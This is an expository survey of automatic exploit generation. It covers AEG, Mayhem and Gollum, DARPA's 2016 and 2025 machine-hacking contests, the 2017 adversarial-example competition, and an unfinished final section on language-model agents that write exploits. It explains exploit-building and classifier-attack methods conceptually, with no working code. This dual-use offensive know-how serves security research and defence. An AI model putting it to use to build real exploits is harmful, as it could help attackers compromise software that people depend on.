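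The tool Sean Heelan built for his 2009 Oxford master's thesis went further, but it required an input that already crashed the program. Heelan explains in *PhD Thesis*, a later blog post, that the tool recorded the crashing run as a formula, added a condition for a successful exploit, and used a solver to work out how to change the input. It could handle overflows that overwrite a return address, a function pointer (another stored address that the program will jump to), or the address to which a later instruction writes. His test cases included a flaw in a large server program that people used.

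### AEG's two conditions

AEG, built at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the search for a bug with the construction of the exploit. It takes a program's source code and looks for an input ε such that

bug(ε) ∧ exploit(ε) = true,

where ∧ means "and". The bug condition holds if ε takes the program along a path that breaks a safety rule, for example by writing outside a buffer. The exploit condition holds if the attacker controls where execution goes next and the attacker's instructions are waiting there. An attacker who only wanted a crash could replace it with a weaker condition, such as a jump to an invalid address, and leave the rest of the method unchanged.

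Avgerinos and colleagues explain the steps with iwconfig, a Linux program for wireless network settings. It has almost exactly the same flaw as the name example, including the 32-byte buffer.

AEG begins with symbolic execution of the source code. When it reaches the copying step, it detects that the write can go outside the buffer, and the solver produces a name long enough to do this. AEG then runs the compiled program on that name and records where the buffer and the return address are in memory. It adds two requirements to the formula. The return address must point to a chosen place in memory, and the bytes there must be the attacker's code, which opens a shell (a prompt for typing commands). The solver then looks for a name that meets all the requirements.

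Finally, AEG runs the program with the solver's answer and checks whether a shell opens. This test catches mistakes in the formula by rejecting answers that satisfy it but fail on the real program. Since iwconfig ran with the administrator's privileges, the shell gave full control of the machine.

AEG needs the compiled program as well as the source code because the source doesn't determine memory layout. Avgerinos and colleagues give the example of code that copies 12 bytes into a 10-byte buffer. This is a bug, but a modern compiler would probably reserve 16 bytes for the buffer, so the extra two would do no damage.

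The overflow also overwrites the bytes between the buffer and the return address. If these include a pointer that the program uses before the routine returns, the program may crash before it reaches the attacker's address. AEG therefore records the contents of this region just before the overflow and can require the exploit to write the same values back.

### Choosing which paths to explore

AEG builds on KLEE, but KLEE by itself found only one of the bugs that AEG exploited, the one in iwconfig. KLEE is designed to cover the whole program, so in a loop that copies a name, it explores an empty name, a one-letter name, and so on, although short names can't cause an overflow.

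Preconditioned symbolic execution adds a condition on the input before the search begins and drops every path that contradicts it. For buffer overflows, AEG finds the largest fixed-size buffer in the source code and considers only inputs at least 10% longer. For a program with 20 independent branches and a copying loop that can run up to 512 times, ordinary symbolic execution may need 2^20 × 512 copies of the run, or about 537 million. Fixing the input length stops the loop from splitting the run and reduces the number of copies to 2^20, or about one million.

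The length condition hardly reduces the number of possible inputs, since it rules out only the zero byte at each position before the end, which is one value in 256, or about 0.4%. But it fixes in advance the result of the program's check for the end of the string, which could otherwise go either way at every character.

A user can narrow AEG's search by specifying part of the input, such as the first few bytes of a valid image file, or even by supplying a complete input that already crashes the program. The search will then miss any exploit that doesn't satisfy the added condition. For instance, if the flaw is in the code that handles malformed headers, requiring a valid header will prevent AEG from finding it.

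AEG also ranks the remaining paths. If it finds a harmless mistake on a path, it moves that path up the queue, because a programmer who got one length wrong may have got another wrong nearby. This worked on tipxd, a network program that reserved one byte too few for a file name. AEG could not exploit that error, but it found an exploitable one further along the same path.

AEG's other rule is to run loops as many times as possible. Many symbolic execution tools stop after a few iterations, perhaps three, because more seldom reach new code. That works for coverage, but overflowing a 512-byte buffer takes more than 512 iterations. AEG uses these rules in place of a feedback signal. They are guesses about where exploitable bugs tend to be, and the formula does not guarantee that they are right.

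Avgerinos and colleagues compared the preconditions by running AEG for up to 10,000 seconds per program. The length precondition almost tripled the number of exploitable bugs AEG found, but it made much less difference to the speed of successful searches.

### Sixteen exploits on unprotected programs

AEG produced 16 working exploits for 14 open-source projects, two of them for previously unknown flaws. Each exploit took 114.6 seconds on average, and the slowest, for the mail program xmail, took a little over 21 minutes. In their conference slides, Avgerinos and colleagues compare AEG with students in a software security class who had written exploits before. The students needed four hours on average to exploit iwconfig, which took AEG about a second.

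Ten of the exploits required no hints from the user. For five others, the user had to specify part of the input. The vulnerable code in xmail runs only on a valid email address, so the user had to tell AEG to include an "@" sign. For the web server corehttp, the user had to supply a complete request, because without one, AEG got stuck working out where the spaces and line endings could go.

The researchers took the programs from public lists of known vulnerabilities, so the results don't show how often AEG would succeed on a program chosen at random. Fourteen of the 16 exploits were local attacks, which require that the attacker can already run commands on the machine. Both unknown flaws involved environment variables, which are settings that a user's session passes to the programs it starts. Avgerinos and colleagues admit that most attacks of this kind are "not terribly exciting".

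They also assumed that two of the protections mentioned earlier, shuffled memory positions and the block on executing data, were absent. Without them, an address AEG recorded in one run would hold the same thing in the next. Even then the exploits were fragile. Starting a program from a different folder can shift its addresses, and AEG had to correct for this. An exploit for a program built with one compiler might also fail on the same program built with another.

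### Mayhem and compiled programs

Mayhem, which the Carnegie Mellon group presented in 2012, does not need source code. *Automatic Exploit Generation*, a later article by the group, describes the system and the state of the work in early 2013. A successor to Mayhem won the Cyber Grand Challenge in 2016.

To analyze compiled code, the group had to model every processor instruction exactly. It spent almost a year removing errors from its model of a few instructions that shift bits left or right. Memory reads were also hard to model when their location depended on the input. If a program converts letters to lower case by looking each one up in a table, for example, the solver may have to consider every position in the table separately. Many tools avoid this by picking one position and ignoring the others. When the group's early tools did so, they missed 40% of the known exploitable bugs in its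 test set. An exploit may need input bytes that become the attacker's code only after the conversion, and the solver can't find those bytes if the tool has already fixed the letters. Mayhem describes stretches of the table with simple equations instead of picking one position.

To test Mayhem, the group first fuzzed 1,168 programs from Debian, a version of Linux, with a very simple script. In 13 minutes the script caused 756 crashes, which the researchers reduced to 52 distinct bugs. They checked the bugs by hand and found five that would let an attacker take control. Mayhem produced exploits for four, each in half a minute or less. It failed on the fifth because a single condition overwhelmed the solver. The condition was unnecessary, and once the researchers deleted it, Mayhem finished in under five seconds.

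Fuzzing leaves people to judge which bugs are exploitable, and automatic exploit generation did part of that work for them. A developer with 52 bugs to fix would know that four of them definitely let an attacker run code, and would have the inputs to prove it. By the time of the article, a larger check of Debian had found more than 13,000 bugs, more than 150 of them exploitable, so sorting them automatically could save a great deal of work.

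A failure to produce an exploit is much less informative than a success. AEG treats a bug as not exploitable if the solver can't satisfy the formula, but the formula covers only one path and a few known techniques. The bug that Mayhem failed to exploit was exploitable. Even a working exploit doesn't show that the bug matters. One of the four exploits was for acpi_listen, and the group was willing to publish it because outsiders normally can't send that program any input.

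Since the exploit condition is a formula, the same method can serve other goals that someone can write as formulas. The solver can also find more than one answer. AEG generated 3,265 different exploits for iwconfig in an hour, and Avgerinos and colleagues suggest that defenders could use such collections to build filters that recognize attacks. Some goals don't fit this form. Avgerinos and colleagues give the example of attacks that recover a secret key by timing an encryption program, because the program leaks the key without breaking any safety rule.

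By 2013 researchers had also begun to deal with the missing protections. *Automatic Exploit Generation* describes work by Schwartz, Avgerinos and Brumley that adapts an exploit for an unprotected machine to work on a protected one. The adapted exploit strings together small pieces of the program's own code, so it doesn't have to execute anything from a data region. This works only if some code stays at a predictable address. For most programs 20 kilobytes of such code was enough, and many programs on Windows and Linux had that much at the time.

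### Heelan's objections

Heelan criticized the AEG paper on his blog soon after it appeared. Avgerinos and colleagues had written that their work refuted the belief that untrained attackers would struggle to find and exploit new flaws. Heelan replied that these flaws were easy ones, the kind that beginners in his employer's introductory class learned to exploit in a couple of days. He had a similar, rival system, which he judged just as strictly. He wrote that it did generate exploits but would need at least two more years of development before it could help a skilled person with the kinds of vulnerabilities typically found in modern systems. The Carnegie Mellon students needed four hours for iwconfig, which fits both accounts, since AEG was far faster than they were but the task was not very hard.

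He also objected to how AEG writes old values back into memory. If one of those values is a pointer to an object whose position changes between runs, the recorded address will probably be wrong on the next run.

His most serious objection at the time concerned the heap, the region where a program allocates memory as it runs. Avgerinos and colleagues had called an extension to heap overflows straightforward. On the stack, the return address sits at a fixed distance from the buffer, but what sits next to a buffer on the heap depends on everything the program has allocated and freed up to then. If it is an unimportant piece of text, overwriting it gains the attacker nothing. To get something useful there, such as an object containing a function pointer, the attacker has to make the program allocate and free memory in the right order before the overflow.

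The run that caused the crash usually contains no information about how to do this. Its formula describes how the program handled one input. The solver can change the bytes of that input, but it can't determine that three other requests should have come first. In a 2012 paper with Julien Vanegue and Rolf Rolles, Heelan argued that better solvers or more computing power can't make up for information that is missing from the model. The Carnegie Mellon group had become more cautious by 2013, when *Automatic Exploit Generation* listed heap overflows on modern systems among the difficult challenges. The article's outlook was still more optimistic than Heelan's overall, and it pointed out that such tools could analyze only a single library call eight years earlier.

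After his doctorate, Heelan argued that the main problem was a "conceptual flaw", the assumption that a solver can turn a crashing input into an exploit in one step. He considered this a bigger problem than symbolic execution's poor scaling to programs as large as a web browser. Once people who write exploits understand a bug, they usually discard most of the crashing input and write something closer to a small program with several stages, only one of which triggers the bug. Heelan found the one-step assumption in every exploit generation system he knew of, including his own from 2009 and all the entrants in the Cyber Grand Challenge.

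### Gollum and exploits built in stages

For his doctorate, Heelan turned to heap overflows in the PHP and Python interpreters, the programs that run code written in those languages. An attacker who can submit code to an interpreter has many ways to make it allocate and free memory. Heelan chose to use only fuzzing-like methods, with light monitoring of the program and no constraint solver.

Fuzzing had played little part in exploit generation until then, except to find the initial bug. According to Heelan, this is because a search by mutation needs a score to measure progress, and exploit writing as a whole doesn't provide one. Almost every change to a crashing input produces either another crash or nothing, with no indication of which change came closer to a working exploit. If the task is divided into stages, each stage can have its own score.

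When arranging the heap, the attacker wants two particular blocks of memory to be next to each other, so a search can score each attempt by the distance between them. Heelan's first heap-layout tool, SHRIKE (2018), took fragments of code from an interpreter's existing tests and combined them at random until the blocks were adjacent. He later used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the combinations that bring the blocks closest together and varies them further. The genetic algorithm solved far more of his test problems than random search but was more complicated to build.

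Gollum (2019) combined such searches into a complete system. Arranging the heap could take much longer than the rest of the work, so Gollum postpones it. Heelan wrote a special memory allocator (the part of a program that hands out blocks of memory) that provides whatever arrangement Gollum specifies. Gollum uses it to test whether the overflow would lead to an exploit under that arrangement. It looks for a way to produce the arrangement in the real interpreter only if this test succeeds. The final exploit still has to work without the special allocator, so the shortcut doesn't lower the standard for success.

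Heelan tested Gollum on ten vulnerabilities that he supplied. He also designed a template language in which a person can write part of an exploit and mark the gaps for the machine to fill. If Gollum can't find a heap arrangement, it may still produce the rest of the exploit and leave the arrangement to an expert. He expected future systems to work this way and to use constraint solvers only for small tasks that require exact reasoning.

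Exploit generation can be divided into stages only if someone knows what the stages are. The distance between memory blocks is a useful score for a heap overflow, but it would not help with a flaw that depends on the timing of two processes. For such flaws, Heelan suggests searching for a suitable schedule. His doctoral work also left out operating system kernels and the random placement of memory. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs*, review AEG, Mayhem, Gollum and many later systems, and conclude that these tools rarely show promise on types of vulnerability they were not built for.

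## Two contests between machines, in 2016 and 2017

In 2016, DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge tested how much fuzzing and constraint solving could do without a person combining them. Each competing machine received unfamiliar programs and had to find their flaws, prove that the flaws existed and repair them on its own. In 2017, Google Brain, a research group at Google, held a contest between programs that attack image classifiers and programs that defend them. Both contests were scored entirely by computer.

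### The qualifying round

More than a hundred teams took part in the qualifying round on 3 June 2015. Each machine had 24 hours to work on 131 purpose-built programs, each with at least one deliberate flaw. A machine earned points for a program only if it repaired a flaw in it. The points doubled if the machine also supplied an input that crashed the original program, and they fell if the repaired version ran slowly or had lost some functions.

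These deductions decided who reached the final. The security company Trail of Bits reported in *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015) that its machine found bugs in 65 programs, the second-highest number, and repaired 94. Only seven teams qualified, and the company came ninth because its repaired programs were the slowest among those of the top ten teams. DARPA had kept its measuring tools secret so that nobody could tune a machine to them. By the company's own measurements, its machine scored 106, enough for second place, but the official score was 21.36. The company had reduced memory use by using more processor time, and the official tools measured a much larger increase in processor time than its own had.

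### How Driller combined fuzzing with symbolic execution

*Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017), an account by the finalists from the University of California, Santa Barbara, reports that every finalist used AFL as its fuzzer. AFL gets stuck at checks that only a few exact values can pass, while symbolic execution of a whole program runs into path explosion. *Driller* (Stephens, Grosen and colleagues, 2016) describes a tool from the same laboratory that uses each method where the other fails.

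Driller starts by running AFL alone. When AFL stops finding new edges, Driller runs the program symbolically on each input AFL has saved. It fixes every input byte at the value AFL gave it, so the run follows a single path. At each branch, Driller checks whether AFL has ever taken the other side. If not, it lets the bytes vary and uses the solver to find an input that reaches the same branch and takes the untried side. AFL then resumes its mutations from the new input.

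One of the qualifying programs modeled electrical circuits. To use its main functions, a user had to send either 13980 or 809110 as a 32-bit number. AFL reached 58 blocks of code and got stuck. The solver found both numbers, and when AFL soon got stuck at another check, the solver passed that one too. AFL then found 271 more blocks without help in the code that reads circuit designs. Driller crashed the program after about two and a quarter hours.

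Stephens and colleagues tested Driller on 126 of the 131 programs, leaving out five that consisted of several communicating programs. With up to 24 hours per program, symbolic execution alone crashed 16, AFL alone crashed 68, and Driller crashed 77. The top-scoring team in the qualifying round had also crashed 77, though Stephens and colleagues acknowledge that they had more time to refine Driller.

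The solver helped with only a few programs. AFL got stuck on 41 of the 58 programs it could not crash. The solver found new inputs for 13 of these, and nine of those programs then crashed. The solver contributed more to the 13 programs than its number of inputs suggests. AFL had found about 28% of the edges in them by itself, the solver added 15%, and AFL found the other 57% by mutating the solver's inputs. The comparison was slightly uneven because Driller had 64 extra processors for symbolic execution, shared among all the programs, but these would probably have helped AFL little on programs where it was already stuck.

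### Two proofs of vulnerability

In the qualifying round, a crash was enough to prove a flaw, but in the final the machines had to show that an attacker could use the flaw. DARPA accepted two kinds of proof for this.

One was control of the processor. The attacking program and the referee's system agreed on two values at the start of the attack. The attack had to crash the target with one value in the instruction pointer, which holds the address of the next instruction, and the other in a second register (one of the processor's small storage slots). It had to control at least 20 bits of each. Forty bits can be set in 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion) ways, so an accidental crash would almost never pass.

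The other was disclosing a secret. DARPA's operating system filled a 4,096-byte region of memory with random data before each run, and the attack had to obtain any four consecutive bytes of it. A random four-byte guess would match somewhere in the region about once in a million tries.

The second test covered leaks that never crash the program, which ordinary fuzzing misses. For a real program, someone has to specify which data is secret, such as the customers' invoices in the billing example. DARPA avoided this by putting the same artificial secret at the same address in every program, so one test worked for all of them.

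The programs ran on DECREE, an operating system built for the contest. It had no files and offered seven system calls, the requests a program can make to its operating system. These let a program stop, send data, receive data, wait for data, obtain memory, release memory and get random numbers. By default, the processor would also execute instructions stored on the stack, so DECREE lacked one of the protections that AEG's developers had assumed to be absent. Many members of Team Shellphish thought DECREE's simplicity was the main reason the contest was possible with the technology of the time.

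Their machine, Mechanical Phish, had three ways to produce a proof. The simplest took an input that crashed the program, changed one byte at a time and recorded which bytes affected the instruction pointer and the other registers. The exact test therefore also guided the search, since each changed byte either altered a register or did not. For harder cases, another component expressed the crash as a formula and used a solver. Because the agreed values were known only during the attack, the team included a small constraint solver in the exploit. A third component looked for leaks by tracing the secret bytes through the program and checking whether four of them could be calculated from its output.

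Even on these simplified programs, building an exploit was harder than finding a crash. Mechanical Phish found exploitable crashes in more than 40 programs but produced 15 exploits. Bugs in Mechanical Phish itself caused some of this shortfall. For instance, a misplaced check stopped it from attacking any challenge that consisted of several programs.

### The final

The seven machines competed in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. The official archive, Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, records 96 rounds in a little over nine hours. Some reports give 95, perhaps because the rounds are numbered from 0 to 95. DARPA introduced 82 challenges, usually with 15 in play at once. Each machine ran its own copy of every challenge and could submit repaired versions of its own copies and exploits against its rivals' copies.

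For each challenge in each round, a machine scored

100 × availability × security × evaluation.

Availability ran from 0 to 1 and fell if a repair slowed the program or broke any of its functions. Security was 2 if no rival exploited the machine's copy in that round and 1 otherwise. Evaluation was 1 plus the share of rivals the machine exploited, so exploiting two of the six gave 1.33. The highest possible score for one challenge in one round was 400. A machine that did nothing would get 200, or 100 if a rival exploited it.

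Installing a repair reduced availability to zero for a round. A machine with no exploit of its own lost 200 points if it repaired a program that nobody was attacking. If a rival was already exploiting the program, the machine lost 100 points in that round and gained 100 in every later one, so it soon made up the loss. However, it was hard to tell which programs were under attack.

The final scores show how much this mattered. The last two columns come from Team Shellphish's analysis of the contest data.

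| Machine | Team | Points | Challenges it exploited | Challenges on which rivals exploited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | ForAllSecure | 270,042 | 11 | 16 |
| Xandra | TECHx | 262,036 | 4 | 14 |
| Mechanical Phish | Shellphish | 254,452 | 15 | 12 |
| Rubeus | Deep Red | 251,759 | 6 | 15 |
| Galactica | CodeJitsu | 247,534 | 9 | 16 |
| Jima | CSDS | 246,437 | 2 | 18 |
| Crspy | Disekt | 236,248 | 6 | 17 |

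Mechanical Phish exploited the most challenges and lost the fewest, yet came third. Its developers had expected about 70% of the challenges to be exploited, so they set it to repair every one. It produced repairs for 78 challenges but withdrew 17 because they broke the program or made it too slow. The lost rounds alone reduced its score by about 17,000 points. Team Shellphish calculates that the machine would have scored 267,065 and come second with no repairs, and would have scored 271,506 and won if it had repaired each program only after attacking it.

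The measurements also contained errors large enough to affect the rankings. No team could have changed anything in a challenge's first round, so all seven should have had the same availability, but their averages ranged from 98.2% to 99.9%. Team Shellphish, which had the lowest, notes that the gap could have changed most teams' ranks, but not Mayhem's first place.

### Whether doing nothing was a good strategy

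Mayhem won despite being inactive for much of the day. fuzyll (2016), a blogger who worked through DARPA's published data, writes that it did nothing for the last 30 or so rounds because data was taking too long to reach it. Team Shellphish says it was offline for most of the second half and that its last successful exploit was in round 49.

To find out how many points were lost this way, fuzyll calculated what a machine would have scored by connecting and then doing nothing. For each challenge in each round, the machine got 100 points if any team's exploit succeeded against anyone and 200 if none did. Its total was 258,500, which would have taken third place and the $750,000 prize. Team Shellphish made a similar calculation but assumed that a challenge, once exploited, would stay exploited for as long as it was in play. That gave 255,678, also enough for third.

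Mayhem finished 11,542 points ahead of fuzyll's imaginary machine, which did nothing. Fuzyll's table of scores implies that Mayhem was already 11,701 points ahead after round 29, so it scored 159 points fewer than the imaginary machine over the remaining 66 rounds. Mayhem therefore lost very little of its lead during its long absence, though it might have earned more points if it had been working.

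Doing nothing scored well because successful attacks were rare. Judging from the totals, and counting each challenge once per round, any machine exploited a challenge in only 259 of 1,422 cases. An idle machine would have received the full 200 points in each of the other 1,163.

The idle machine's third place is uncertain. As fuzyll points out, the count omits any exploit that failed against six repaired copies but would have worked on an untouched one. Only 41 more exploited cases would have put the idle machine behind Mechanical Phish. The calculation also assumes perfect availability. At the 98.2% that Team Shellphish's machine averaged on unmodified programs, the idle machine would have scored about 253,950 and come fourth. But it would still have beaten more than half the field, and the calculation supports the weaker claim that most of the machines would have done better by leaving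 more programs alone.

The same strategy would have scored nothing in the qualifying round, where a program without a successful repair scored zero. DARPA scored the qualifier using its knowledge of where it had put the flaws. In the final, a machine lost points for a flaw only if a rival exploited it. According to fuzyll, the change was a reasonable way to reward machines that could both prove a flaw and repair it, and the idle machine's score reflects how incomplete the real machines were.

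On the evening of the final, the program's manager, Mike Walker, claimed "clear proof of principle that machine-speed, scalable cyber defense is indeed possible", in DARPA's *"Mayhem" Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016). The machines found, exploited and repaired flaws in unfamiliar programs without help, which supports a modest reading of his claim. But Mayhem scored less than half of the 568,800 points that a perfect machine could have earned, and Mechanical Phish's repairs did more harm than good.

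The organizers of the hacking conference DEF CON then invited Mayhem to play against human teams in the conference's own tournament, which lasted about 48 hours. Walker thought a machine might have an advantage in the first few minutes but said that any finish "save last place would be shocking" (DARPA, 2016), and Mayhem did finish last.

### The contest on adversarial examples

The other contest was part of the 2017 NIPS conference, a large machine-learning conference. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) explain in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* that they wanted to test defenses better than researchers usually tested their own. A new defense may survive its inventor's attacks because it is strong or because the attacks were weak. A contest gives independent teams a reason to build strong attacks.

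The contest had three tracks. In the first, an attack had to change pictures so that an unknown classifier gave any wrong label. In the second, it had to produce one particular wrong label. In the third, entrants submitted classifiers meant to resist both kinds of attack. By the deadline on 1 October, the organizers had 91 attacks of the first kind, 65 of the second and 107 defenses. They ran every attack against every defense on 5,000 new pictures that they had kept secret.

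For each batch of 100 pictures, a program picked a limit on changes at random from 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255 and passed it to the attacks. It then trimmed any change that exceeded the limit, so every picture that reached a defense was within it. The organizers had checked the true labels by hand beforehand, and each case was decided by comparing the defense's answer with the true label.

A defense's score was its average accuracy over all pictures and all attacks:

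score(d) = (1 / (|A| · N)) · Σ_a Σ_k [d(a(x_k)) = y_k].

Here A is the set of attacks and N is the number of pictures. The bracket is 1 if the defense d gives picture x_k its true label y_k after attack a has changed it, and 0 if not. An attack's score was the share of cases in which it fooled a defense. When scoring the attacks, the organizers left out any defense that crashed or ran out of time on any picture. An attack therefore got no credit for crashing a defense, whereas a crash had been enough to prove a flaw in the qualifying round of the Cyber Grand Challenge.

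### Attacking a classifier without seeing it

The attackers could not query the defenses or compute their gradients. In three optional practice rounds they got an overall score, but it didn't show how a particular picture had fared against a particular defense. They therefore attacked classifiers of their own and relied on transferability, the tendency of pictures that fool one model to fool others. Kurakin and colleagues write that between a few percent and almost all such pictures transfer, depending on the models and the data.

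A team from Tsinghua University, TSAIL, won both attack tracks. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) describes its method. An attack that takes one large step along the gradient transfers fairly well but is weak. One that takes many small steps fools its own classifier almost every time, but the changes may exploit peculiarities of that classifier and have little effect on others. TSAIL's attack also took small steps, but it based each one on the accumulated gradients of all the steps so far:

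g ← μ · g + ∇J / ‖∇J‖₁, then x ← x + α · sign(g).

In this formula, ∇J is the current gradient of the loss. Dividing it by its size, ‖∇J‖₁, prevents a single large gradient from dominating. μ sets how much of the earlier gradients to keep, and α is the length of a step. In the track where any wrong label counted, the team set μ to 1, so earlier gradients kept their full weight, and took ten steps. It also attacked eight classifiers at once by averaging their outputs, on the theory that a change fooling all eight is more likely to fool a ninth.

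This attack fooled the defenses in 78.2% of cases on average, compared with 34.6% for the organizers' best baseline. Making a defense give one particular wrong label was much harder, and TSAIL won the track for that task with 40.2%. Another team, FatFingers, found that images made to get a chosen label from one classifier often lowered the accuracy of other classifiers but almost never made them give the chosen label.

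### The winning defense

TSAIL won the defense track too. Its entry passed each picture through a denoiser, a neural network trained to predict the attacker's changes and subtract them. In training, the denoiser's loss compared a cleaned picture with the original by the values they produced inside the classifier, rather than pixel by pixel:

L = ‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖₁,

where x̂ is the cleaned picture, x is the original and f_l is the output of one of the classifier's last layers. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) explains that the entry averaged the outputs of four classifiers, each with its own denoiser, trained on 14 kinds of attack.

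After the contest, Kurakin and colleagues also calculated each defense's accuracy against whichever attack hurt it most.

| Defense | Rank | Average accuracy | Accuracy against its worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSAIL | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| iyswim | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| Rafael Moraes | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| Organizers' best baseline | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The winning defense thus failed on 88% of the pictures from one competing attack, whose makers had never seen the defense. This hardly affected its score, since the published totals imply that the average covered 145 attacks, and no single attack could lower a defense's score by more than 0.7 percentage points. Most attacks in a large field may be weak, but a real attacker would use the strongest. The defense with the best worst-case result ranked 24th, and it still misclassified almost half the pictures from the attack that worked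 best against it.

Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested the denoiser against an attacker who could see the whole model. The denoiser is an ordinary neural network with no random steps, so an attacker can treat it and the classifier behind it as one function and compute gradients through both. Athalye and Carlini did this with unmodified projected gradient descent, a standard method. At 4/255, the strictest limit in the contest, accuracy fell to 0%. They could also make the classifier give any label they chose 100% of the time.

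They used the code and trained models that the denoiser's developers had released, and they don't mention the contest. The winning entry was larger, with four classifiers, so they broke the method but not the exact program that won. Averaging four such classifiers probably wouldn't have prevented the attack, since an attacker can compute gradients through an average as well.

The developers had claimed some resistance to "white-box" attacks, by which they meant attacks by someone who knows the classifier but is unaware of the denoiser. Athalye and Carlini reply that such an attacker is too weak to be of interest, because any serious attacker would consider that a defense might be in place. Many earlier defenses could already resist attackers who were unaware of them.

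### What a win proved

In both contests, a successful attack was good evidence of a flaw, regardless of who else was competing. If an exploit puts an agreed value in the instruction pointer, the program has a usable flaw. If a picture within the limit gets the wrong label, the classifier has made an error, and anyone with the picture and the classifier can check it.

A defense's score depended on its opponents. In the Cyber Grand Challenge, a program counted as secure in any round when no rival exploited it, and no machine lost points on more than 18 of the 82 challenges. Yet Mechanical Phish alone had found exploitable crashes in more than 40 programs, which means many programs scored as secure were vulnerable. The 95.3% accuracy at NIPS has the same weakness, because it was measured only on the images that 145 programs produced.

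DARPA's rules allowed adaptive attacks, since every machine could download its rivals' repaired programs and look for ways around the repairs. But teams could add code that crashed or slowed analysis tools, so Team Shellphish did not risk running its heavier analysis on rivals' programs and knew of no team that did. The repairs therefore faced mostly exploits written for the original programs, just as the NIPS defenses faced images made for other classifiers.

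The two wins also differ in how much they show about targets outside the contest. After the final, ForAllSecure, the company that built Mayhem, looked for bugs in real software. Its *Applying Cyber Grand Challenge Technology To Real Software* reports new ones in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and in the web server sthttpd, both of which people had already fuzzed heavily. This is the company's own account and covers finding bugs, not exploiting them, but others can look up the bugs by their public identifiers. The NIPS attacks carried over less evenly. The runner-up in both attack tracks tested his pictures on classifiers he had not used to make them, at the loosest limit. They fooled an undefended classifier 92% of the time and two classifiers trained on adversarial examples 63% and 58% of the time.

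Kurakin and colleagues had described their contest as stronger evidence than researchers' tests of their own defenses, but weaker than a mathematical proof. They also wrote that denoising fails once the attacker knows about it, although it can work in practice against one who doesn't. The win supports the claim that it can work against an unaware attacker, at least for the average attack. If the organizers had published the defenses and held one more round, the winner would probably have lost first place, because the attack that later broke it was standard and many entrants could have run it.

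## Language models that write software exploits

In August 2025, nine years after the Cyber Grand Challenge, DARPA held the final of another contest between machines, and this time every team could use large language models. Over the following year, researchers used language models to write complete exploits, some of which worked despite modern protections.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

The organizers of the AI Cyber Challenge replaced the purpose-built programs of 2016 with real open-source projects in C and Java, including the network tools curl and Wireshark, and planted 63 flaws in them. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, analyzed the contest's database and the code of all seven finalists. They report that the organizers wrote most of the flaws by hand and modeled them on earlier flaws, so that a language model could not have memorized them from its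 training data. The machines ran for about 143 hours. The runner-up, Trail of Bits (2025), notes that the rules prohibited human interaction.

In 2025, a machine could prove a flaw with just an input that made the program behave abnormally, for example by crashing. *Antiproof* (2026) calls this a "proof of vulnerability" and reserves "proof of exploitability" for a demonstration of what an attacker can do to a deployed system. For instance, reading one byte past the end of a buffer is enough to stop a program built with a sanitizer, but an attacker would struggle to use that read on its own. The 2025 targets were much more realistic than those in the 2016 final, but the exploit condition was easier to meet.

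According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the teams together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. Some accounts give lower percentages because DARPA first put the number of planted flaws at 70 and later corrected it. The teams' systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and produced patches for 11 of them. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws and 12 patches.

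DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines this as the cost of one success, which could be a proof, a patch, a verdict on a bug report or a set of linked findings. It gives total spending as $359,000, which implies about 2,360 successes if both figures cover the same work. That count almost certainly includes repeats, and Zhang and colleagues mention that one team submitted more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. Dividing the spending by the 54 planted flaws gives about $6,600 per flaw. One team working alone would probably spend less per flaw, since the seven teams often found the same ones.

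Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, ahead of Trail of Bits with 219.4 and Theori with 210.7. Much depended on whether the machines kept running. Trail of Bits stopped making progress after the third of seven phases and Theori after the fourth, probably because Wireshark's compiled files filled about a terabyte of disk space. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a machine using only standard methods would have finished in the top three if it had run reliably. Several of them work at Georgia Tech, which was part of Team Atlanta, but their estimate does not favor the winner's techniques.

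### What language models added to fuzzing

To see how much the language models contributed, Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzers on the same programs in a laboratory, for up to six hours per entry point. Fuzzing alone found 34 of the 63 flaws. It found 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs have to satisfy more rules and many of the flaws cause delays instead of crashes. Six of the seven teams each found 7 to 16 flaws that the laboratory fuzzers had missed, 22 different flaws altogether.

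Every team ran several fuzzers in parallel, and six used a language model to produce seed files for them, usually by having it write a short Python script that generated the file. Five teams also had a model read the code and write an input meant to trigger a flaw, often after it had picked out suspicious places. They gave the model tools such as a debugger and coverage reports. They then passed all its attempts, even the failed ones, to the fuzzers, because a fuzzer might mutate an input that almost worked into one that caused a crash. Three of these teams also sent information from the fuzzers back to the model.

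This is similar to Driller, with a language model in place of the constraint solver. Only Team Atlanta still built a fuzzer that also used constraint solving. The language models helped most where the contest supplied a recent change to the code, which narrowed the search. Fifteen of the 22 additional flaws were in such tasks. The models also got past some checks that defeat mutation, such as compression. A random change to a compressed file usually makes it unreadable, but a language model can read the code and write a script that recompresses the altered contents. Neither the fuzzers nor the teams got through several steps of encryption, where the models' errors accumulated.

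Shellphish tried to improve the fuzzer's feedback signal. Its language model annotated the program so that the fuzzer received information beyond coverage, which no other team did. Theori departed furthest from this approach and relied mainly on language models. Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* quotes the team's leader, Tyler Nighswander, as saying that its system would still function without the parts that don't use AI.

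### Forty exploits for one flaw

In January 2026, Heelan tested language models on writing working exploits, which the contest didn't require. *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* describes agents he built on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can run commands, read the results and decide what to try next.

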